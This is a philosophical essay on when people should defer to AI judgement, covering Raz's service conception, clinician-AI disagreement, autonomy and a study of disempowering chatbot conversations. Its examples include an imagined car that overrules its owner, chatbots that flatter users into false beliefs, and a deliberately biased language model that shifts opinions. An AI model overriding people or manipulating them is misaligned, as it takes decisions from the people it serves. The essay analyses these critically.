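In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. He calls his answer the service conception because, on his view, an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people who follow it.

The main test is the normal justification thesis, which says that one party normally has authority over another if she is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by working out for herself what those reasons require. A patient at the clinic has reason to take whichever drug will help her most, whatever anyone tells her. If she would get that drug more often by accepting the program's choice than by choosing for herself, the program passes the test. The result can differ from person to person. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) discusses Raz's example of a pharmacologist,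 who need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should defer to it on subjects she knows less about. A program could likewise have authority over most doctors but not over the rare specialist who outperforms it.

Kirby (2017) identifies two further conditions in *The Service Conception*. Under the dependence thesis, an authority must try to weigh the reasons that apply to the people it directs. A program comes close to doing this if it looks for the drug most likely to help the patient rather than the one with the highest profit margin.

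The independence condition limits authority to matters where it is more important to act correctly than to decide for oneself. Kirby traces it to Raz's view of autonomy, on which people partly create what is valuable in their lives by taking on projects, causes and relationships. They therefore sometimes have reason to make a decision themselves even though someone else would make it better.

Raz also holds that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the considerations against it, whereas ordinary advice is only one more consideration to weigh. He calls this pre-emption. The directive gives people a reason to do as it directs, together with an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Ideally,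 the board has already considered what members might say for and against the toys, so a member who weighs her own reasons again before deciding whether to comply is counting them twice. Raz compares the directive to a court's judgment, which stops the parties from reopening the case. The member may still think the board got it wrong, as long as she doesn't act on that thought.

Placani uses the same club to explain the independence condition. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by letting the board decide the rule. But if having a say in some rule were an important exercise of her autonomy, the condition might fail, however wise the board was.

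### What a better record leaves undecided

Raz's test can apply to the clinic's program even though the program doesn't issue commands that anyone has a duty to obey. Raz was thinking of commands that impose duties, but he also compares following an authority with following advice and using technical devices. In all these cases, he says, people keep their ultimate self-reliance, because they use their own judgement to decide what to follow. Kirby argues that this holds only if people have good grounds to believe that the authority meets the conditions. A doctor who followed the program only to avoid being sacked might prescribe better, but she would not be acting on her own judgement that the program was worth following. The clinic's staff do have good grounds, because they know the program's record.

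A program that outperforms someone at a task, and works toward the goals she has reason to pursue, therefore satisfies the normal justification thesis for her. But as with the accuracy argument, we can't tell from its record how much deciding for herself is worth, so whether it meets the independence condition is still open. Woods and Weizenbaum could both accept Raz's account and still disagree about which decisions people should make themselves. On this account, whether to trust reliable AI is a separate question for each kind of decision.

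Raz gives no scale for weighing the value of deciding for oneself against the value of acting correctly. Placani argues that this is a serious difficulty, because someone may be unable to rank the two and so can't know whether an authority is legitimate, although Raz holds that legitimate authority must be knowable. Many cases are easy, though. Hardly anyone needs to choose the dose of her own antibiotic, and most parents would insist on naming their own child. The difficulty affects the cases in between, such as a choice between two cancer treatments with different side effects.

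The condition does little to protect the doctor's role, because Raz bases it on the idea that people shape their own lives by making decisions. A patient who would have deferred to her doctor makes no fewer decisions when the program replaces the doctor. The condition is therefore a better reason to ask the patient which side effects she would accept than to keep the doctor in charge.

### From action to belief

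The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief. She argued that if someone is a better judge of a question than I am, I should let that person's judgement pre-empt my own reasoning about it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether the same applies to machines. He thinks some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning systems in a much better position than their users to find the truth about some subject. Such an authority needs no beliefs or intentions of its own. AI Preemptionism is the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim.

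The main argument for deferring to a system with a better track record than mine is that I will be right most often if I simply adopt its answers. Mixing in my own opinion can only lower my accuracy. Lange adds that AI systems don't get tired, and he thinks they may be less exposed than human experts to social and economic pressure. The second claim is doubtful, since the companies that build these systems face plenty of both.

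The independence condition has no obvious counterpart here. A parent's wish to choose her child's name gives her a reason to choose it herself, but no reason to think the child will like it. Someone can therefore let a program's verdict replace her own opinion about what will work and still make the decision herself. Even if AI Preemptionism were true, it would not show that the clinic should let its program prescribe.

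Lange rejects the view, arguing that three standard objections to it become stronger when the authority is a machine. The first is uncritical deference. Authorities make mistakes and may lack information that a layperson has, but users of an opaque system that is usually right may assume it has already taken their information into account. The second is entrenchment. People who let an authority replace their reasons may be unable to notice when it has gone bad, and AI systems can also shape what their users see. Lange says such systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn people. This is too sweeping, since language models often express doubt and write out their reasoning, although a fluent explanation doesn't necessarily show how the system reached its answer. The third is that users lose their own grounds for belief. A doctor who drops her medical reasoning in favour of an unexplained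 diagnosis can't support or build on her belief.

In both uncritical deference and entrenchment, people misjudge how reliable a system is or what information it has used. These are good reasons to check a system, but they are weaker objections to deferring to it when the doctor knows its error rate and what information it uses. The loss of grounds, by contrast, would occur even if every diagnosis were correct.

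As an alternative, Lange proposes that users treat the AI's output as one reason among all the evidence they have. On his version, a user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
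- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He argues that this keeps experts mentally engaged and gives people a reason to supervise AI that is neither political nor moral. He concedes that few current systems would qualify as authorities, though he thinks some well-tested programs for reading medical images come close. In practice his rule looks more like pre-emption with exceptions than constant weighing.

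### Seventy per cent against ninety

Suppose that a person and an AI each answer 100 questions with two possible answers, and that before anyone looks into a question, both answers are equally likely. The person is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent. They make their errors independently, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the person gets wrong. On average, the results are:

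| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 |

The person and the AI agree on 66 of the 100 questions and are right on 63 of those, so a shared answer is about 95 per cent likely to be correct. They disagree on the other 34, and the AI is right on 27 of them, or about 79 per cent. When they disagree, the person's confidence in the AI's answer should therefore fall from 90 per cent to about 79, but she should still act on that answer. A believer in pre-emption and a believer in total evidence would therefore act the same way in all 100 cases.

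They part when the person knows something unusual. The strength of a piece of evidence can be measured by how many times likelier she would be to find it if her answer were right than if the AI's were. Call this ratio *L*, and let *q* be the AI's accuracy. If the AI lacks her evidence, she should follow her own answer only when

*L* > *q* / (1 − *q*).

To outweigh the verdict of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, a person's evidence must favour their answer by more than nine to one. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the threshold is ninety-nine to one. The person's ordinary opinion, right seven times out of ten, is worth only seven to three. Meehl's broken leg would easily clear the threshold. A doctor's memory of a patient's bad reaction to a drug might also clear it, if nobody had put the reaction in the record. If that memory is worth nineteen to one, then against the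 90 per cent AI the odds are nineteen to nine in the doctor's favour, and she is about 68 per cent likely to be right.

Lange's exception for new evidence is therefore too loose if users take it as permission to overrule the AI. Users often have information that the AI lacks, but it is rarely worth more than nine to one. Lange also suggests giving the new information to the AI and asking again, which is often the better course. If the AI gives the same answer after properly accounting for the information, the doctor can no longer count that information as something the AI lacked. The threshold also varies by case. If the AI is properly calibrated and reports only 60 per cent confidence in an answer, evidence of more than three to two is enough to overrule it.

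Raz considered a compromise in which people give an authority's view some extra weight, say 20 per cent, without letting it replace their own. According to Quigley, he rejected it because a person who adopts the authority's view after the extra weighting errs at the authority's rate, but when she still disagrees, she errs at her own higher rate. The table supports his argument for a person whose opinions are all equally well supported, since she is right in only seven of 34 disagreements. But Raz assumed that no other relevant information was available. Quigley replies that when a person still disagrees after the extra weighting, it is usually because she does have other information, so those cases are not a fair sample of her judgement.

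Suppose, again with invented figures, that in 100 cases out of 1,000 the person has evidence that makes her right 95 per cent of the time, while in the other 900 she is right about 67 per cent of the time. Her overall accuracy is still 70 per cent. If she always follows the AI, she gets 900 right. If she overrules it whenever they disagree in one of her 100 strong cases, she does so about 14 times, is right in nine or ten of them, and gets about 905 right overall. Using her total evidence therefore gains her only about five cases in a thousand, and only if she can tell which cases are the strong ones.

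### Dr Parker and the blood clot

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, examine a disagreement that is harder to reduce to a single ratio. A 75-year-old patient arrives at hospital short of breath, with mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Untreated lung clots can kill, but anti-clotting drugs can cause bleeding, and this patient has bled from the gut before. Studies disagree about whether clots this small need treatment. An imaginary AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of an anti-clotting drug. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and watch the patient closely.

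Pozzi and colleagues criticise three ways of settling the disagreement. They think that deferring to the AI relies on inflated claims about its accuracy and ignores what Dr Parker learns by seeing the patient and talking to her. The EU's AI Act and many medical guidelines want people to be able to overrule the AI, but there is little guidance on when they should. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose calling in another doctor whenever the first disagrees with the AI, but that takes time the patient may not have, and the other doctor might suggest a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues would rather treat the disagreement as information. Dr Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of the drug, which takes some account of PE-TER's recommendation without following it.

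The example doesn't test pre-emption directly, because PE-TER performs only about as well as human clinicians. When two equally accurate judges disagree, each is equally likely to be right until there is additional evidence, and Raz would give neither authority over the other. The paper also doesn't show that the middle course is better. A short course of the drug might carry much of the bleeding risk and give less protection than the full dose.

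If PE-TER were right nine times in ten, Dr Parker would have more reason to defer to it. She has seen that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her that past experience with these drugs makes her worried about bleeding. Some of this is evidence about what the drug would do. To justify overruling PE-TER, that evidence would have to favour Dr Parker's view by more than nine to one, after allowing for whatever is already in the patient's record. But the patient may also be saying that she would rather risk another clot than another bleed. That is a preference, and it can't be weighed against evidence. If PE-TER's recommendation treats the two as equally bad, it may be wrong for this patient even if its risk estimates are accurate. Pozzi and colleagues themselves note that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. Dr Parker could replace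 her own estimate of the bleeding risk with PE-TER's and still leave the choice between the two risks to the patient, as the independence condition would require.

Pozzi and colleagues also warn that a doctor and an AI may agree on a wrong answer, which makes the doctor surer of it. Kempt and Nagel's rule requires a second opinion only when the two disagree, and Pozzi and colleagues consider this unwarranted when nobody knows in advance who is right. The rule makes sense if the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. In the table, answers on which the two agree are wrong about 5 per cent of the time, while following the AI in a disagreement is wrong about 21 per cent of the time, so a hospital with few doctors to spare should check the disagreements first. But suppose the doctor also gets wrong every question the AI gets wrong, perhaps because both learned from the same flawed studies.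 They then agree on 80 questions and are wrong on ten of those, while the AI is right in every disagreement. Calling in another doctor only for disagreements would miss all of the AI's errors. A hospital therefore needs to know how far its doctors and its AI make the same mistakes before it can decide which cases to check.

### Following by habit

Quigley thinks it is a mistake to exclude reasons at all. Laws have to be simple enough for everyone to use, so even a good law will be wrong for some people, who may be able to see this without being experts. In his example, a government responds sensibly to a pandemic by restricting travel between districts. Someone has a seriously ill relative a few streets away, across a boundary, who can't get proper care. She knows nothing special about pandemics, but she knows that the boundary had to go somewhere and that its exact position has nothing to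 do with her relative's needs. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. It can arise on any subject, so nobody can list in advance the subjects on which she should defer.

Raz allowed people to disregard an authority's mistake when it is so clear that they can see it without deliberating. Quigley answers that many serious mistakes make a directive look suspicious without being obvious. To find out whether a suspicious directive is mistaken, a person has to weigh the reasons for and against it and be prepared to act on what she finds, which pre-emption forbids.

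Quigley recommends a habit of obedience instead. People usually drive to work by the same route without thinking, but if they see roadworks ahead, they stop and consider all the alternatives. A good habit, in his sense, is automatic in normal circumstances and gives way to unrestricted deliberation when something unusual turns up. It saves most of the effort that pre-emption saves, and it doesn't require anyone to ignore what she has noticed. A doctor with this habit would ordinarily prescribe what the program picked. If a patient mentioned a medicine that was missing from the record, the doctor would think the case through and might still follow the program.

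The objection was aimed at laws and is somewhat weaker against AI. A law sets one rule for a whole population, whereas the clinic's program chooses separately for each patient, so fewer of its errors will come from applying a general rule to an unusual person. Both can still go wrong when information is missing.

Whether the habit does better than strict pre-emption also depends on how well people recognise exceptions. In the example with 1,000 cases, overruling the AI in the strong cases gained five correct answers. If the person also mistakes 22 ordinary cases for strong ones, and doesn't correct herself after thinking them over, she loses the whole gain. Quigley allows for bias by suggesting that people might depart from an authority only when they are, say, more than 75 per cent confident. Against a program that is right nine times in ten, this would require evidence stronger than 27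 to 1 against its verdict. A doctor who kept to that standard would seldom overrule the program, so an observer would find it hard to tell her from someone who had accepted pre-emption.

Quigley observes that the better a government is, the less often citizens have reason to interrupt their habit of obeying it, and the more stable the habit becomes. He sees this mainly as a benefit, though he warns that any habit can become too entrenched. But in the clinic, the habit of following a program is safe only if the doctor notices when a patient is unusual. A doctor who has stopped questioning the program, as Nguyen's experienced climber has stopped questioning the rope, may no longer look at patients closely enough to notice.

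## Whether following good advice costs a person their autonomy

Raz's independence condition reserves some decisions for people to make themselves. Kant and Mill, writing much earlier, say more about what people might lose by handing those decisions over. Both thought that someone who lets others do her thinking fails to run her own life, even if the others think well.

### Kant's doctor and Mill's automatons

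In his 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant defines immaturity as "the inability to use one's own understanding without the guidance of another". He says people bring it on themselves when they have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. He thinks most people are happy to stay immature because it is convenient. They can rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience, and a doctor to decide what they should eat. Such a person can say "I need not think" as long as he can pay. People can now pay for a single AI assistant to do all three jobs.

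Kant criticised only people who could judge for themselves but don't dare to. Someone who asks an AI to read her chest scan lacks the knowledge to read it herself, so on his definition her dependence isn't her own fault. But most adults can form a view about what to eat, whom to marry and how to vote, even if a good adviser would do better. Kant also accepted that people who start thinking for themselves will do it badly for a while, and compared them to children who learn to walk after a few falls.

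Mill writes in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while one who chooses his own has to observe, predict, weigh things up, decide, and stick to his decision. Mill was writing about custom, and he gives three reasons for not simply following it. The people who formed the custom may have had too little experience, or misinterpreted the experience they had. The custom may be right in general but wrong for this man. Even if it is good and suits him, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of the abilities that make him distinctively human.

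A reliable AI that knows its user well would remove the worries about narrow experience and poor fit. It would also undercut Mill's argument, later in the book, that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. That leaves the claim about human abilities. Mill concedes that a man could follow a good path and avoid harm without using his own judgement, but asks what such a man would be worth as a human being. He then imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thinks replacing the men and women of his day with these machines would be a considerable loss, even though he considered them poor specimens of what people could become.

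Mill's passage, often quoted against automation, imagines machines replacing people altogether, whereas someone who follows an AI's advice is still there to benefit from the results. The passage shows that a person's worth isn't just a matter of what gets done, which few people would deny, but not how much a person loses if she goes on living her life while something else picks its direction. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, quotes Mill's next thought, that human nature is "not a machine to be built after a model" but a tree that has to grow from its own inward forces. That is a claim about how people develop. Whether someone who follows advice still governs her own life is a separate question, which depends on what autonomy requires.

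### Two verdicts on Clara

Suppose Clara asks an AI system whether to marry the man she has been seeing, which of two jobs to take, and which party to vote for. The system has detailed information about her. People who follow its recommendations are more likely to say years later that they are glad of their choices than people who decided alone. Clara follows its recommendation each time. She has thought about whether she wants to live like this, and she does, without pressure from anyone.

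On an endorsement account, Clara is autonomous. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it isn't governing himself. Clara wants to follow the system's advice, and she is happy to be moved by that desire. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. He accepted that a person could autonomously choose to live at someone else's command. On these accounts, it doesn't matter who came up with Clara's plan, as long as she endorses it.

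Other accounts add that the person must be competent to decide. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply such a condition to people who use AI to support their decisions. They divide autonomy into authenticity, meaning that a person's values are really her own, and competence, meaning that she has the abilities she needs to act on them. They assess both separately for each area of life, so a doctor could lose autonomy in diagnosis and keep it elsewhere. Competence includes being able to sense when one's own judgement may be going wrong. A radiologist can see that a patient isn't holding his breath and pause the scan, but AI systems rarely give a comparable warning when they are about to fail. Buijsman and colleagues argue that users who can't tell a good output from a bad one can't reliably tell whether their decisions serve their values.

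If autonomy requires people to exercise this competence, Clara is not autonomous in the three areas she has handed over. She didn't compare the jobs or work out what she wanted from a marriage. She couldn't say which of the system's recommendations was most likely to be a mistake.

But the evidence in *Autonomy by Design* supports a weaker requirement. Engineers could add the missing warnings, as Buijsman and colleagues recommend, for example by alerting users when a case looks unlike the ones the system learned from. If Clara's system correctly warned her that it was often wrong about marriages like hers, she could tell when to be careful and still do none of the deciding. Buijsman and colleagues also say that some losses of autonomy don't matter. A programmer who can no longer write certain code alone may be no worse off if she writes better code with an assistant. They consider losing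 control over decisions and values much more serious, but they don't say much about why. Anyone who thinks Clara must do the deciding herself, even with perfect warnings, still needs Mill's argument or a similar one.

Their argument about authenticity is also a problem for endorsement accounts, because a person's values at the moment of choice may result from influences she never noticed. They describe an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media was good for society, using a language model that the researchers had biased toward one side. Writers tended to take the model's side, and when the researchers asked for their own opinions afterwards, those were also closer to the model's. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing views, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

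Buijsman and colleagues infer that small shifts like this could accumulate until people hold values they would reject if they knew how they had acquired them. They propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it. This seems a sensible minimum, though the experiment tested only a deliberately biased assistant's effect on an opinion about social media, not on anyone's deepest values. Under this condition, Clara's endorsement isn't enough by itself. If the system gradually talked her into wanting to defer, and she never noticed, Dworkin would also have doubts about her autonomy, because he thought manipulation could undermine an endorsement.

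If nothing of the kind has happened, the two accounts conflict over Clara. The conflict is partly over the word "autonomy", since she has one kind of control over her life and lacks another. The substantive question is whether the control she has is enough.

### Choosing to let someone else choose

Clara's friends might defend her by pointing out that she chose all this. Their argument would run as follows:

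1. People who govern their own lives may decide which questions deserve their attention.
2. Clara decided, freely and knowing the system's record, to let it settle these questions.
3. Whatever follows from a free and informed choice is the chooser's own doing.
4. So Clara still governs her own life.

People already reason this way about surgeons and pension funds. Raz likewise thought that people stay self-reliant if they judge for themselves whom to follow. The argument seems right for a single decision. But if it had no limits, someone who chose at eighteen whom to follow could count as autonomous for the rest of her life, even if others made every decision after that.

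In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers an extreme case, whether a man may sell himself into slavery. We let people dispose of their own lives out of respect for their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all further use of his liberty in one act, which defeats the purpose of letting him make the sale. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that people be free to give up their freedom. Kant had made a similar point about a church that binds its members to a fixed creed forever. He allowed a person to put off thinking for himself for a time, but not to renounce it.

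Clara's case is different, since she can ignore the next recommendation and nobody will make her obey. The slave's contract is objectionable because it is both permanent and general. Permanence alone would not make it objectionable, since having children and giving away a kidney are permanent too, but people who do these things can still decide other things afterwards. Mill's conclusion is also about which contracts the law should enforce, so Dworkin could accept it and still say that the man was autonomous when he signed.

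The case for delegation therefore depends heavily on whether Clara could manage without the advice if she wanted to stop. After twenty years of following recommendations, she might have every right to choose her next job herself but no idea how to go about it. Loss of skill can make a reversible arrangement permanent without anyone having decided that it should be. She also needs some occasion to reconsider, and she may never have one if the advice keeps turning out well. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that professionals should regularly do their tasks without the AI, much as pilots and doctors already have to keep up their skills. Clara could do the same by making some of her larger decisions alone. The researchers know of no evidence yet on whether such training would make up for the lack of warnings.

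Krook rejects the whole defence. He argues that people would lose their autonomy to an AI much cleverer than they are, even if it acted in their interests and gave them better careers and love lives. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court takes away someone's right to run her own affairs and gives it to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears was under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, although she was well enough to perform on world tours. Krook thinks people would have to either decide for themselves and do worse or submit and do better.

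The comparison leaves out the most important fact about Clara, which is that she can change her mind. A court imposed the conservatorship on Spears, and she could not end it that way. Another of Krook's examples has the same problem. He reports insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to his best friend's birthday party on a wet night. The owner loses some control over his life because the car overrules him. If it had warned him that the roads were dangerous and let him drive, he would have lost no control, even if he then decided to stay at home. Krook connects the two cases by predicting that institutions will come to resist human decisions once machines make better ones. That may happen, but it doesn't show that following good advice is itself a loss.

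Krook also claims that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. He cites American slaveholders who defended slavery by saying that their slaves were happy, and answers them with Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. This is a good answer to the slaveholders, but it is less useful against Clara, because the misery of slaves can't show what would be wrong with losing one's autonomy and being truly content. Slavery also involved violence and the sale of people's children, so the loss of choice was far from the only thing wrong with it.

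The slaveholders' claim does point to a more serious difficulty, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. People tend to adjust their desires to fit what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who has never had much say in her own life may stop wanting it, and her contentment is then poor evidence that she has lost nothing.

Clara's contentment could be adaptive in two ways. She might be happy to defer only because she has had no practice at deciding for herself, or she might have grown to love whichever man the system picked. In the second case, her happiness ten years later doesn't show that he suited her. The system's record has the same weakness, because it is based on people saying they are glad of their choices. If people usually become glad of whatever they chose, an adviser could build an excellent record by recommending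 almost anything. A comparison with people who decided alone would help, but only if both groups adapt equally. Those who trusted a system with a good reputation might have fewer regrets because they never pictured the alternatives.

People also adapt to choices they made themselves, so adaptation can't be a reason to dismiss every contented person who delegates. A fairer test is how the preference arose. If Clara made her own decisions for fifteen years, hated doing so and then handed them over, she knows what she is giving up, while someone who has asked an AI about everything since the age of ten does not. The argument from choice is a good defence of people who know the alternative, hand over a limited range of decisions and could take them back. It is much weaker for someone who has never made a major decision for herself, even if she is just as happy as Clara.

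### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks people will face a dilemma whether or not they want to delegate decisions to AI. He distinguishes agency, roughly the ability to pursue one's ends effectively, from autonomy, which he describes as ownership of one's judgements. As life gets more complicated, people who refuse AI's help will face more choices than they can handle while competing with people who accept it. They may eventually lose faith in their ability to get anything done. People who accept the help may find that the priorities guiding their lives are less and less their own, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

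Koralus objects to having a well-meaning AI steer people toward what is good for them, even if they remain free to refuse, because this would be nudging on an enormous scale. A nudge changes what people do without taking away any of their options, as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. He gives the example of ordering dinner in a hurry. Left to himself, he would pick fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, even if he thought about it for an hour. But the delivery app shows him what is most popular in his area today, and he orders that because he is afraid of missing out. The app showed him nothing false and removed nothing from the menu, but he made a choice he wouldn't stand by.

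Koralus concludes that a judgement is a person's own if it would survive the questions she ought to consider, even if she never actually asks them. He calls this state erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). For example, someone who stocks her fridge with care, rather than with cake and champagne, can eat whatever she finds there without thinking, because the choice would hold up if she did think about it.

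This view gives a third verdict on Clara. She may follow the system without working through its reasons, so the standard is less demanding than Mill's. But she must do more than feel happy about deferring. Her decision must also be one she would keep if someone asked her the right questions. If she would drop the job once someone asked how she felt about living far from her sister, the decision to take it wasn't really hers.

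To help people reach judgements of this kind, Koralus wants AI to work more like a philosophy tutor. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is true belief held for a good reason. The tutor describes someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, and asks whether that person knows the time. Most students say no and change their minds about knowledge. Although the tutor asked the question, the student changed her view because of her own judgement about the case. A good tutor makes sure that students consider the main questions and accepts that they may reach a different conclusion from his. Similarly, Clara's system could ask what she would miss if she moved for the job, and leave the decision to her.

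Koralus acknowledges that questions can steer people too. The tutor's opinions influence which questions he asks, and a manipulator can easily pass for a philosopher. Koralus therefore wants the system itself to seek the truth, and he wants users to control their own systems, keep their conversations private, and choose among competing products. This is a design proposal, and he offers no experiment showing that people who use such a system end up with judgements that are more their own.

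The proposal also has a drawback when the AI is reliable, because Clara will sometimes choose worse if the system keeps its answer from her. Koralus thinks people can take direct answers to many questions, but marriage is different. He cites the philosopher Ruth Chang for the idea that people partly discover their values by making decisions. If Clara only finds out what she wants from a husband by thinking about whether to marry this one, there was no settled answer for the system to find beforehand. Asking her questions would then help her get the decision right as well as keep it hers. An assistant could also give Clara its recommendation and then ask the questions most likely to change her mind about it. She would benefit from its accuracy, but she might find it hard to think freely after hearing the answer.

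### What people hand over to a chatbot

Clara is invented, but many people already ask chatbots what to do about their partners and their jobs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. On their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that don't reflect her own values, or acts against those values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, of three kinds:

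- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the AI agrees that her colleagues are spying on her.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over decisions or actions that express her values, for example by sending her boyfriend messages that the AI wrote.

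One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe reality distortion potential, which occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that small percentages can mean many people. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion potential.

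Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about personal matters. They made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent each of those about health and those about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use. People were also more likely to have such conversations if they were in distress, emotionally attached to the AI, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

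The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had led to actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of them. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages the AI drafted and immediately regretted it, with "It wasn't me" a typical comment. The study found no clear case of a distorted value judgement, but someone who has taken on another's values may never notice. People who regret what they did also don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

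Much of this concerns an AI that is doing its job badly. Conversations most often distorted reality through flattery, where the AI confirmed what the user already believed. Nobody defends relying on a system that does that. The other two kinds are closer to Clara's case, because the user asks for a verdict or a script and the AI supplies one, which may even be good.

Sharma and colleagues don't think that deferring is disempowering in itself. Children rightly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority over them. On their definition, deference is disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't the person's own, or actions that go against her values. They say the same about losing skills. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is just as able to see the world accurately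 and act on what she cares about. Losing a skill matters only if she needed it to do those things. They are concerned with what happens to people in a particular situation, and a person's abilities can decline without anything going wrong in that situation.

Clara would therefore not count as disempowered, provided that the system told her the truth and its recommendations matched her values. But the study's measure would probably flag her anyway, because it counts handing over value judgements and important decisions as potential for disempowerment. A high rate in personal conversations thus shows that people often hand these over, but not how often they are worse off for it. The definition is also stricter in one respect, since Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their values for themselves. They think even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering a user if it substitutes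 its own value judgements for hers. A system that told Clara what to want from a marriage would run that risk, even if she was happy with the answer.

The rates are also less precise than they look. The model's ratings were within one step of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but that counts a moderate case labelled severe as a success. When something happens in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, a few wrong labels can change the rate substantially. The study covered one company's product and looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone over time. It also had no comparison group. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they already find it hard to decide, and researchers can't use an observational study to distinguish that from a chatbot making them worse at deciding.

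In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common over time. The increase sped up around when new models came out, but the kind of people giving ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, but fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values. The lower ratings are unsurprising, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for.

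Companies use human preferences to train their assistants, so these ratings could encourage disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 artificial prompts, using a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers are most helpful, honest and harmless. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so it didn't encourage them as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

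Sharma and colleagues suggest that the users' approval may expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The second explanation fits Kant's view that most people are glad to let a pastor be their conscience. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated an assistant that asked them what they wanted instead. A positive rating is also a weak sign of endorsement in Frankfurt's sense. It records that someone liked the conversation when she rated it, but a person can like something without endorsing her desire for it, as an addict may with a drug. To find out whether people really want to defer, researchers would have to ask them months later whether they are glad they let the AI decide. It would help to include some people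 who had made similar decisions on their own before.

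## Deferring to AI about right and wrong

Few people would think less of a doctor who asks a pharmacist what dose of a drug to give and then gives it. But most would find it odd if she asked him whether to keep a promise to her sister and kept it only because he said she should, even if he was an excellent judge of such things. Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for accepting a moral verdict on someone else's word without seeing why it is right. They disagree about whether the oddness of moral deference is a sign that something is wrong with it.

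Suppose Marta has promised an elderly neighbour not to tell his children that his memory is failing. He still drives. He has shown her the result of a driving assessment, which he passed, though it rated him somewhat more likely than most drivers to cause a crash. So Marta knows roughly how dangerous he is, but she can't decide whether that much danger justifies breaking her promise. She asks an AI system, it recommends telling the children, and she tells them.

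### Knowing that and understanding why

If Marta had asked how likely her neighbour was to crash, she would have been deferring about a fact, as the doctor does with the dose. McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) is about people who already have the facts and defer only on the moral question. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) quotes a later paper in which McGrath explains why this is puzzling. If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people are presumably better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer about geography. It does seem stranger, so perhaps there are no such facts. Sliwa doubts that this solves the puzzle, because the theories that do without moral facts and can still make sense of moral disagreement cannot easily explain the strangeness either.

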